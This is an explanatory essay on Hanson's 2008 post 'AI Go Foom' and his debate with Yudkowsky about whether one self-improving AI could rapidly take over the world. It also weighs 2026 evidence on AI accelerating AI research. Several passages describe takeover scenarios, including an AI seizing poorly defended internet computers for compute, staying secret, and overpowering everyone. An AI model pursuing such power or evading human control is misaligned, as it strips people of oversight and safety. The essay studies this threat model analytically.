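# Robin Hanson's 2008 post "AI Go Foom" and its argument that one AI could suddenly take over the world

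## The post and the exchange it came from

"AI Go Foom" is a short post that the economist Robin Hanson wrote in November 2008 for Overcoming Bias, a blog to which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also contributed. In three paragraphs, Hanson gives his best reconstruction of Yudkowsky's argument that a single computer could improve itself so quickly that within days it went from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Hanson put the chance of this below 1%, and he wrote the summary because he wanted something definite to answer. He and Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean an AI's very fast rise from weak to overwhelmingly powerful by improving itself.

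Hanson taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He had been an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to *Reason* magazine's contributor note, *Robin Hanson*. Yudkowsky worked at the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose ultimate values and behaviour would be good for people. Their blog covered systematic mistakes in thinking and how to correct them, and the two were its main writers until the forum LessWrong was founded in 2009, according to the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page. MIRI later collected their dispute in an ebook, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where a newcomer today is most likely to find the post.

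### The idea of an intelligence explosion

The basic idea dates from the 1960s. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, published it in 1965, in a passage reproduced on the reading site Bookmate. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

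In the passage, Good's machine is already far above human level when the explosion starts, and he gives no timetable. The scenario in Hanson's post is more extreme because the machine starts below human level and its whole rise takes days.

The mechanism in either version is recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement to an AI makes it better at finding the next one. Plenty of software improves itself in a weaker sense. A chess program that learns by playing against itself gets better at chess, but its method of learning doesn't improve. A recursively self-improving program would improve its learning method too, and the new method would find improvements that the old one would have missed.

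If that loop runs fast enough, the result is a hard takeoff, the more formal name for a foom, which takes months at most and perhaps only days. LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion* attributes the speed to hardware, because once machines do the research, progress moves at the pace of transistors instead of human neurons and continues until it reaches physical limits. A soft takeoff reaches the same limits more slowly. According to Byrnes (2025) in *Foom & Doom 1*, people in the debates of a decade or two earlier typically pictured a small team with very little computing power building a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months.

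Hanson seemed to credit Yudkowsky with the idea, and Yudkowsky replied in a comment, "You give me too much credit". He named Good as the source and added that numerous other AI researchers believed something similar. Hanson answered that he had not meant to suggest otherwise, but complained that earlier descriptions had been "pretty hand-wavy" compared with the detail economists usually work out when they argue about growth. He asked Yudkowsky which presentation of the idea was the best, so that he could criticise that one.

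### How Hanson came to write his opponent's argument

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been discussing related questions since June. Hanson had estimated future growth by looking at the few occasions when growth suddenly sped up, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. On 23 June 2008 Yudkowsky responded with a long post on why a machine able to rewrite itself would break with that pattern, and Hanson replied the same day. Among other objections, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky had "as yet said nothing" about what his theory implied for "transition inequality", that is, how far whoever reaches a new technology first pulls ahead of everyone else. Both men were about to travel, and the June exchange ended there.

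Hanson resumed the exchange on 12 November, with posts asking whether a company or a laboratory could take over the world by improving its own tools. Yudkowsky's first full post of the new round, on 18 November, was about method. He wrote that for familiar kinds of problem, it is safest to take the "outside view" and assume that things will go roughly as they went in similar past cases. For something truly new, he recommended what he called the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes at work and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the support strongly favors one side. He felt able to make predictions like "Things should speed up here", but not to say how much a doubling time would shrink. Hanson commented that it was about time to hear the analysis itself.

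He then published "Setting the Stage", also dated 18 November, to record where the two of them stood. By his count, they agreed on seven points. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and was already worth considering. It could feasibly be built in two ways. Programmers might write it directly, from a few big insights and many small ones, or engineers might copy real human brains into computers as emulations, programs that think as the originals did. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. Many people say silly things about the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite. Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies. Long historical trends provide some evidence about the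 future, but not strong evidence. Some people should be working out how to make machine intelligences "friendly".

The two men agreed on a lot, which is easy to forget when reading the later posts. Both took the subject seriously and thought the danger was real.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed modestly about whether emulations or hand-coded AI would come first. Hanson expected emulations. He accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that success in direct coding was many decades off, while trend projections put emulation about two to six decades away. Yudkowsky thought hand-coding was more likely to come first. Their larger disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

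The second figure is Hanson's impression of Yudkowsky's view, and "over 10%" could mean anything from just above 10% to near certainty. Hanson attached no deadline to either number. Still, the two estimates differ by at least a factor of ten, even though the two men agreed on most of the background. Hanson attributed the gap to the concepts each of them used. His own came from the study of economic growth, and many analysts had applied them to many different events. Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had developed himself, which few others had adopted or tested. Hanson wrote that it was therefore up to Yudkowsky to show how those concepts led to the conclusion that hand-coded AI would come soon, and in the form of "a single suddenly superpowerful AI".

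Over the next two days the pair argued about concepts instead. In Hanson's example, you need to know a hammer's length, head mass and flexibility to work out how hard it hits, but its texture and colour to judge it as a wall decoration. Whether something else is "like" a hammer depends on which of these you care about, so he thought calling a comparison deep or superficial settled nothing. In a reply dated 20 November, Yudkowsky wanted to know where a concept comes from before trusting it. In his example, you can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. You can also predict it from his biochemistry and how the poison acts on his nerves and muscles, even if you have never seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI called for the second kind of reasoning, because nothing like it had happened before.

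Hanson's point about the burden of proof and Yudkowsky's about novelty were both fair, but none of this was the argument Hanson had requested. Yudkowsky had also posted a history of the origin of life, and Hanson replied that he could not imagine they disagreed about anything important in it.

### The text of the post

"AI Go Foom" opens with Hanson quoting a request he made in "Setting the Stage". He writes that because it "didn't prod a response", it is up to him to summarise Yudkowsky's argument as best he can before responding. The summary is fewer than two hundred words long.

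The post's first paragraph argues that, other things being equal, machines are better placed than people to improve themselves. A machine intelligence can rewrite all of its source code and redesign all of its hardware. Human brains could in principle alter themselves just as freely, but people understand themselves so poorly that they mostly change by "thinking new thoughts".

The second paragraph argues that this advantage affects how fast intelligence grows. A mind that has no arbitrary limit on its capacity and concentrates on improving itself can "probably" do so indefinitely. Its intelligence (Hanson puts the word in quotation marks) may grow slowly while it is dumb, but grows faster as it gets smarter. The rate also depends on how many of its own parts the mind can usefully change. A machine can change more of its parts than a human brain can, so other things being equal, its intelligence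 must grow faster.

In the third paragraph Hanson concludes that the system that grows faster "eventually wins", whatever handicap it starts with. If the advantage in growth rate is large enough, a single computer "could well" go from below human intelligence to "so smart it could take over the world" in a few days. He ends the argument with "QED" and asks Yudkowsky, "is this close enough to be worth my response?" If not, he asks whether Yudkowsky could suggest something closer.

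The passage gives Yudkowsky's view rather than Hanson's, as is clear from the text around it and from the figure of less than 1% that Hanson had published days before. Read on its own, it could easily pass for Hanson's own opinion, because he states each step in the present tense without adding "Eliezer thinks." He took the opposing side again in a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011. In his write-up, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he still thought it "quite unlikely" that one AI team could find an innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks.

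The summary also covers only part of what Hanson had asked for. In "Setting the Stage" he asked why hand-coded AI would come soon and why it would come as one suddenly dominant system. The three paragraphs don't address the first question and only describe what happens once a self-improving machine exists. Their only answer to the second is the principle that the faster grower wins.

### The date, and the order of the chapters

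The ebook, which MIRI released for free, has 62 chapters in four parts. It contains the blog posts by Hanson, Yudkowsky, and their guests Carl Shulman and James Miller. It also includes a transcript of the 2011 debate, Kaj Sotala's summary of the whole dispute, and a long technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. "AI Go Foom" is chapter 10, and it opens the second part, "Main Sequence", after nine chapters of "Prologue". That position suits the first attempt by either man to put the disputed argument in one place.

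The date printed under the chapter title, 10 November 2008, cannot be right, because Hanson begins by quoting a post of 18 November and remarking that it had gone unanswered. The web address of the original confirms the month. Apart from two chapters from June, the surrounding chapters are in chronological order, and "AI Go Foom" falls between two Yudkowsky posts dated on LessWrong to the early hours of 20 November and of 21 November. The best estimate is therefore 20 November, give or take a day. The printed "10" may be a one-digit error for 19 or 20.

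The two June chapters are more misleading, because they come immediately after Hanson's closing question and look like the answer to it. Chapter 11 is by Yudkowsky, who calls it a "down payment" on his views, and chapter 12 is Hanson's rejoinder. Both are posts from 23 June, written about five months before the question. Chapter 11 was later retitled, and the LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists it under its original name, "Optimization and the Singularity". The June chapters were probably placed there because chapter 13, Yudkowsky's post of 21 November, follows up on them and is hard to understand without them.

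At the time, Hanson got only a hurried comment, in which Yudkowsky described his thesis differently and said he would rather answer in a post, though anyone who reads straight through will think Hanson got a full reply and rejected it. The post of 21 November did not satisfy Hanson either. He commented under it that the two of them could not debate much more until Yudkowsky "directly" made his key argument, and suggested a pause until Yudkowsky felt ready. Yudkowsky blamed a clash of styles. He liked to go through the premises in order and settle each disagreement as it came up, whereas Hanson wanted to start from the conclusion and work back.

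## The argument step by step, and Yudkowsky's correction

Hanson's three paragraphs contain four premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine intelligence can rewrite all of itself, which people in practice cannot do.
2. A mind without arbitrary capacity limits can probably improve itself indefinitely.
3. Its growth rate rises with its intelligence and with the number of parts it can usefully change, so all else equal, a machine outgrows a human brain.
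4. A faster-growing system eventually wins.
5. So if the advantage is large enough, one computer could rise from below human level to world domination within days.

Hanson wrote no equations, but the third step is a claim about growth, and a simple equation shows how much depends on it.

### Growth that speeds itself up

Let I stand for the machine's capability, and suppose that:

growth rate of I = a × I^b

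The growth rate is the proportion by which I increases per month. The number a reflects how much of itself the machine can usefully change, and b measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the capability it already has. If b is zero, extra capability does nothing for the growth rate, and I doubles at regular intervals, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If b is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If b is below zero, each takes longer. Here is what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months:

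| b | Successive doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 … | 3.3 years |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 … | 75 years |

Capability keeps rising in all three cases, so each satisfies the premise that a mind can improve itself indefinitely. The takeover scenario also requires b to be above zero, or a to be enormous from the start. In his summary, Hanson simply asserts that growth "gets faster as it gets smarter".

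When b is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. The first takes 12 months, and all the doublings together, however many there are, never take more than about 41. The first thousandfold gain takes almost 40 months, and all further growth happens in the last six weeks. After 18 doublings, the machine is about 260,000 times as capable as at the start, with two and a half days left. A process that lasts years can therefore end in a few days of explosive growth. But for the machine to be below human level when those days begin, as in Hanson's scenario, it must have started at less than a 260,000th of human level.

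Nobody should expect infinite capability in month 41. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives the general formula for the date, which in this notation is 1 divided by a × b × I^b, with I at its starting value. It also shows why such dates can't be taken literally, using a 1960 example in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the same family to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a month after the 2026 paper appeared. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes the infinity is real. A curve like this might still fit well over a huge range of capability before reaching some limit.

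Ord also shows that "gets faster as it gets smarter" can describe more than one kind of growth. In one of his examples, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of capability. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the total time still grows without limit, so there is no date at which capability becomes infinite. Growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed to design and build each better system shrinks towards zero. Ord expects the runaway phase to end when developers or machines can't shorten that time any further.

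The mathematics was already available in 2008, when Hanson complained that descriptions of the idea had been hand-wavy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits Ray Solomonoff with first discussing this type of growth for self-improving AI, in 1985.

### Catching up from behind

The premise that the faster grower wins holds under the right conditions. If a machine starts 1,000 times weaker than its leading rival but doubles every month while the rival doubles every year, it catches up in about 11 months. If it starts a million times weaker, it catches up in about 22 months, so even a huge handicap only delays the result. This assumes that the rival never adopts the machine's methods, though 11 months is a long time in which to copy them.

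"Eventually" can also mean after a very long time. A machine that doubles every 11 months would need about 110 years to close the same thousandfold gap with a rival that doubles every 12 months.

If smarter minds grow faster, a machine that starts out weak also grows slowly at first. With b at 0.5, being 1,000 times weaker cuts its growth rate by a factor of about 32. If the rival's growth speeds up with capability in the same way, the machine catches up only if its greater freedom to change itself more than makes up for that factor. Hanson's phrase "No matter what its initial disadvantage" is therefore guaranteed to hold only against a rival whose own growth isn't speeding up.

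### What the "QED" leaves open

Hanson's conclusion begins with "if" and describes what "could well" happen. None of the premises specifies the size of the machine's advantage, so they show at most that a takeover in days is possible. You could accept every step and still agree with Hanson that the chance is below 1%.

By saying "all else equal", as he does twice, Hanson sets aside the main reason growth might slow down. In the model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, better AI systems speed up progress by doing better AI research, but progress also slows because researchers find the easy improvements first. In the version of this model that Ord discusses, b is how much progress increases with extra research labour, after allowing for duplicated work, minus how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If b is negative, self-improvement slows down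 even though the machine can rewrite every line of its code. Hanson later objected to the growth claim on similar grounds.

Being able to rewrite all of its own code also doesn't help an AI much unless it knows what to change. Hanson himself says that people understand their brains too poorly to redesign them. A machine less intelligent than a human might understand its source code no better than people understand their brains, even with full access to it.

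The largest gap in the argument is that its premises compare one machine with one human brain, but to take over the world, the machine has to outdo billions of people and all their tools. In a December comment, Hanson estimated the world's capacity at about ten billion times that of one human. If the world's capacity doubled every year, a machine that started level with one person and doubled every month would need about three years to overtake it. Yudkowsky didn't accept that you can add people up like this. He pointed out that a chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume, but four chimpanzees don't equal one human. If he was right, a machine with a much better mind could beat the world long before it matched the sum of everyone's abilities.

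### Flat or FOOM

In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky replaced Hanson's premises with a procedure. He used "optimization" to mean any process that finds rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones, including natural selection and human invention. He proposed breaking the history of optimization down into the resources each process had, how efficiently it used them, and which new designs it could reach. He would then fit reasonable curves to that history and apply them to an AI that uses many of its ideas to make itself more efficient. The resulting curve, he wrote, "is either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)".

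Yudkowsky illustrated the feedback with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the wheelbarrow moves at constant speed, a graph of the distance covered is a straight line. If its speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He called this folding the graph in on itself, and thought a self-improving AI would do the same to the graphs of evolution and of science.

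The wheelbarrow example only produces steady doubling, the case where b is zero. Yudkowsky made the case for faster growth in his December posts, where he discussed Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Human researchers, whose brains stay the same, have produced exponential progress in computers. If the computers did the research, he argued, it would be very odd for progress to stay merely exponential. In his simplest equation for this, progress becomes infinite at a finite date. He did not take that literally, and wrote that equations of this kind cannot really describe a self-improving AI.

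The folded graph is based on a distinction from his June post between the object level, the things a process improves, and the meta level, the process that improves them. In evolution, cats and butterflies are on the object level and natural selection is on the meta level. Products of evolution rarely change how evolution works, though sex and DNA did. Human inventions accumulate in much the same way, while the brain that produces them keeps the design it had when farming began. Science and writing help people use their brains better without changing that design.

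A self-improving AI would have no fixed part of that kind. Suppose someone asks it to design a better method of storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI uses such a method itself. It can install the new one and then work on the next problem with an improved mind.

Hanson's version has no threshold, and the machine does all the improving itself. In Yudkowsky's version, a weak machine makes little progress alone, because asking it to improve itself is like telling a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain. He gave examples of self-improvement that soon stops. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, may be able to optimise its own code, but only once, for a gain of perhaps 50%. Eurisko, an earlier program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, improved some of its own rules of thumb, which then made a few more improvements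 before the process stopped. Human programmers would have to improve an AI until each improvement led to enough others to keep the process going.

Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold with a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 more, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.0006 more, the reaction grows. The analogy is good for showing how a tiny difference can decide whether a process stops or grows, but it doesn't show that the growth is fast. At 1.0006 per cycle, doubling takes about 1,155 cycles, which is 19 minutes if a cycle lasts a second and 22 years if it lasts a week. How long an AI takes to find, build and test an improvement therefore matters as much as whether it has crossed the threshold.

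Yudkowsky also thought that a gradual rise would require improvements to get harder at exactly the right rate, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole". In the simple growth law, the keyhole is not that narrow. With a first doubling of 12 months, a thousandfold gain takes about 14 years if b is −0.1 and about 30 years if b is −0.3. Yudkowsky counted very slow progress as flat, such as an AI needing 50 years to make the changes it already had in mind, but a 14-year rise is neither flat nor a foom. His account ran through a chain of levels, from natural selection to brains to science to particular inventions, and feeding the end of that chain back into its beginning may well make middling results rarer. But he described the chain mostly in words and did not calculate how wide the keyhole was.

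In his reply to the comment, Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that object-level innovations leave growth rates alone while meta-level ones raise them. He wrote that growth economists pay close attention to which changes raise growth rates, and he wanted to see how their distinction compared with Yudkowsky's. The request was reasonable, since an economist would distinguish an invention that makes a country 10% richer once from one that makes it grow faster every year after. In the growth law, the first kind raises I and the second raises a. But if b is above zero, any rise in I also raises the growth rate, which makes the two kinds harder to separate. Yudkowsky had already allowed for this in his June post, where he described object-level discoveries opening the way to others at an accelerating pace.

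### How fast is fast enough

Yudkowsky returned to Hanson's summary on 2 December and called it one entry "in the bestiary, albeit a major one". Another was an AI that improved too slowly to matter until it took over poorly defended computers on the internet and gained enough computing power to cross the threshold. He also allowed for a less likely case in which a machine couldn't redesign itself and programmers improved it fairly smoothly up to average human ability.

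The "few days" also needed correcting. On 1 December Yudkowsky had defined "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". On 10 December he told Hanson to allow "some number of years" to bring an AI to the critical point. The next day, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that a foom lasting two years "will still carry the weight of the argument". That is a large concession on speed. If a takeover needs about sixty doublings, as Hanson had guessed, there must be one every three hours for the whole rise to take a week, but only one every 12 days for it to take two years.

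Yudkowsky still expected something quicker. A processor of the time performed about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He considered that a narrow range, so he thought a foom would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. He called this a "pretty naive version" of the reasoning. It treats each tenfold increase in the number of operations as about equally likely to be the one needed, and it ignores experiments and construction work that a faster processor can't speed up.

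Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year of a two-year foom, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". A reader commenting under *What I Think, If Not Why* argued that a longer foom also increases the chance that another AI elsewhere is going through one too, a problem that secrecy would not solve.

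## Whether self-improvement keeps speeding up

### Hanson's case from economic history

Hanson did not accept the step in his summary where growth "gets faster as it gets smarter". As an economist, he saw long periods of steady doubling in history, with rare jumps to a faster pace. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. He forecast that after another such jump, the world economy would double every week to a month. Doubling every month would be about 180 times as fast as today, an increase larger than one of the earlier jumps and smaller than the other. Doubling every week would be a larger jump than either.

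Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast. At one doubling a month, the world economy would grow about a thousandfold in ten months. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expected the new pace to hold steady and the whole world to share it. In the growth law, each of his jumps raises a, while b stays near zero between jumps.

Yudkowsky objected in June that the new pace of growth must depend on which invention causes the jump. If the invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in an economy that doubles every seven years. But he argued that a self-improving AI that thinks millions of times faster than people would not be "bound to one-month economic doubling times". Hanson replied that his forecast was an overall estimate across the inventions that might come next, and that he had never claimed they would all have the same effect.

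In his rejoinder, chapter 12 of Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson then tested Yudkowsky's theory against the past. He reasoned that if changes to the meta level drive growth, the largest speedups should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He compared this with five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. None matched the first group and perhaps two matched the second, though he admitted that the fossil record is poor. The arrival of humans, farming and industry also seemed to have raised growth by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's theory appeared to imply a much larger increase for humans than for the other two.

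Hanson also thought the theory got the causes wrong. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. He thought farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large enough economy could support.

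Yudkowsky felt "a bit overinterpreted". He had not even been thinking of farming as a major innovation. He thought it mattered because it fed many more brains, and later because surplus food supported cities, specialists and eventually writing. In November he added that he wanted to measure how fast a process finds better designs, something that population and output may not reflect. For example, a wolf that burns 10% more energy to hunt 20% better is a better wolf, but the same territory may then support fewer wolves.

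That is a good reason not to infer the pace of innovation directly from the size of an economy, but it left Yudkowsky's theory with little evidence. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to cause a speedup if past ones had not. Yudkowsky explained that such changes are rare, so most of history consists of one object-level discovery leading to the next. If so, there are very few past cases from which to predict what a self-improving AI would do.

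Hanson's other objection in June, which did not rely on history, was that the ability to change its own meta level need not give an AI "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes".

### Loops that add up to steady growth

In "Wrapping Up", a December post, Hanson argued that economies are full of things that speed each other up, yet the total usually grows exponentially. He said that equations can easily go to infinity if they include only two factors that help each other and leave out everything else, including diminishing returns. He had made a similar point in November about tools that people use to improve other tools. Sets of tools sometimes improve each other very quickly for a while, but these bursts usually run out, and he counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

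Yudkowsky answered that all the loops in today's economy still pass through the unchanging human brain. He also addressed the worry that each equal gain in intelligence might take exponentially more work. He wrote that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and did not need exponentially more time for each step towards humans.

I think Hanson made the stronger argument in this exchange, because evolution is a weak guide to whether self-improvement keeps speeding up. Nobody has a way to divide the change from ape to human into equal steps, so it is hard to say whether the steps were getting harder.

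### Sixty doublings

In "What Core Argument?", posted on 10 December, Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week. Hanson guessed that this would require sixty doublings, one every 2.8 hours. He wrote that hardly any AI researchers or growth economists would forecast growth that fast over so wide a range, and that the usual historical comparisons did not suggest it either.

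Yudkowsky did not accept the figures. He allowed some years to reach the critical point and estimated growth of two to six orders of magnitude after it. By then he expected the AI to have nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, and to be able to overpower everyone else without growing further.

The smaller range, two to six orders of magnitude, is about 7 to 20 doublings. A rise that takes a week needs a doubling every 8 to 25 hours, but one that takes two years, which Yudkowsky was willing to allow, needs a doubling only every five to sixteen weeks. That is no faster than the monthly doubling Hanson thought possible for the whole world economy. On these numbers, the two men disagreed much less about speed than about whether one machine could grow that fast while everyone else stood still.

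They also disagreed about whether returns to self-improvement would diminish near the human level. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect this, because he thought the visible flaws in human thinking showed that evolution had left plenty of room for improvement. Hanson did not think the flaws supported that conclusion. They do make it unlikely that human intelligence is close to a ceiling, but we can't infer from them how much research it takes to fix each one. Economies also have plenty of visible flaws, and they still grow at a fairly steady rate.

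### The loop that exists now

In the AI industry of 2026, AI systems write code, run experiments and help train their successors, which then do more of the same work. This loop is not one program rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can also involve AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure working together.

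*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects signs that AI's part in the self-improvement loop is growing. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

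Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated that an eightfold increase in code implies at least a doubling of each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

### Returns to research

Whether self-improvement keeps speeding up depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort.

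If r is 1, the research total has to double for quality to double again. The work required and the effort available both double, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. If r is 2, the total has to grow by 41%, and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If r is two-thirds, the total has to grow to 2.8 times its size, and each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. These are the three cases in the earlier table of doubling times, because b equals 1 − 1/r in this model.

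Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate r in their March 2025 report for Forethought. They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown, and found that software had probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. They concluded that the first systems able to fully automate AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without new chips.

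Their estimate uses the number of researchers to measure all research effort. But researchers also need chips for experiments, so if the supply of chips grew faster than the staff, total effort also grew faster than the staff, and r is lower. Eth and Davidson recognised that limited computing power could hold back experiments and that training each new generation could take months, but they thought better algorithms could shorten both. As long as a training run takes months, though, an AI could rise within days only through improvements that need no new run.

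Cunningham and colleagues used a fuller model to ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. For this to happen in their model, the product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research, the extra research effort that a more capable AI provides, and the extra capability that better algorithms provide.

They estimated the return to research at about 1, since algorithms had become roughly three times as efficient each year while research inputs had also roughly tripled. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Gaining one point on the index requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. With a return of about 1, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to keep progress from slowing.

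Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how much each point had actually raised engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. That would be a gain of about 9% per point, though Cunningham and colleagues thought fourfold was very likely too high. They concluded that the self-improvement loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger.

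The conclusion changes with the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. In the same formula, that figure lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% is enough. Another listed estimate, 2.5 times a year, raises the threshold to about 18%. The companies know more than outsiders about how fast their algorithms improve, and the paper calls for them to publish data that would settle the question.

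Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. If AI speeds up only one of two processes that training depends on, the other soon limits progress. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, and think acceleration is more likely at first in work with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics. The takeover in Hanson's post would require more than acceleration in such work, because it would also depend on skill at tasks where nobody can quickly check the answer.

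### Measurements from inside the companies

The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR.

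The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

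Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

Anthropic's speedup may instead be a one-off gain from reasoning models that OpenAI had already seen. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's speedup came a year later and was about the same size. Epoch AI's figures for the best models from any company fit this explanation. They have risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without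 reasoning.

If METR is right about the cause, its finding supports the premise that a more capable AI improves faster, but it does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining. In the simplest version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop at 60% of the threshold makes long-run growth about 2.5 times what it would be without the loop. Anthropic's pace could therefore double while the loop still depended on new staff and chips.

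OpenAI's data show a sharper change. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case from OpenAI's own code, before it is trained to act as an assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

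This is weaker evidence for the post's premise than it looks, because it doesn't show what caused the break. A backlog of human work could produce the same pattern. The LessWrong user gw (2026) pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president had described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

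Loss also doesn't track capability closely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

### The sceptical reading

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks the self-improvement loop is much too weak for a foom. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argued that real research is harder than benchmarks, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed merely to keep progress from slowing. He still expected AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

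The figures from Cunningham and colleagues, 9% against 15%, mean the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger. Naam's gap is much wider. A loop as weak as his would raise long-run growth by only about 11 to 25%. That is hard to reconcile with METR's later estimate that AI had caused most of a doubling at Anthropic, but it easily fits nostalgebraist's view that reinforcement learning caused the doubling.

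A single doubling of the pace of progress fits Hanson's pattern of occasional jumps and Yudkowsky's accelerating curve equally well. A second and a third speedup, each coming sooner than the last and without a matching rise in chips and staff, would be evidence for Yudkowsky's curve.

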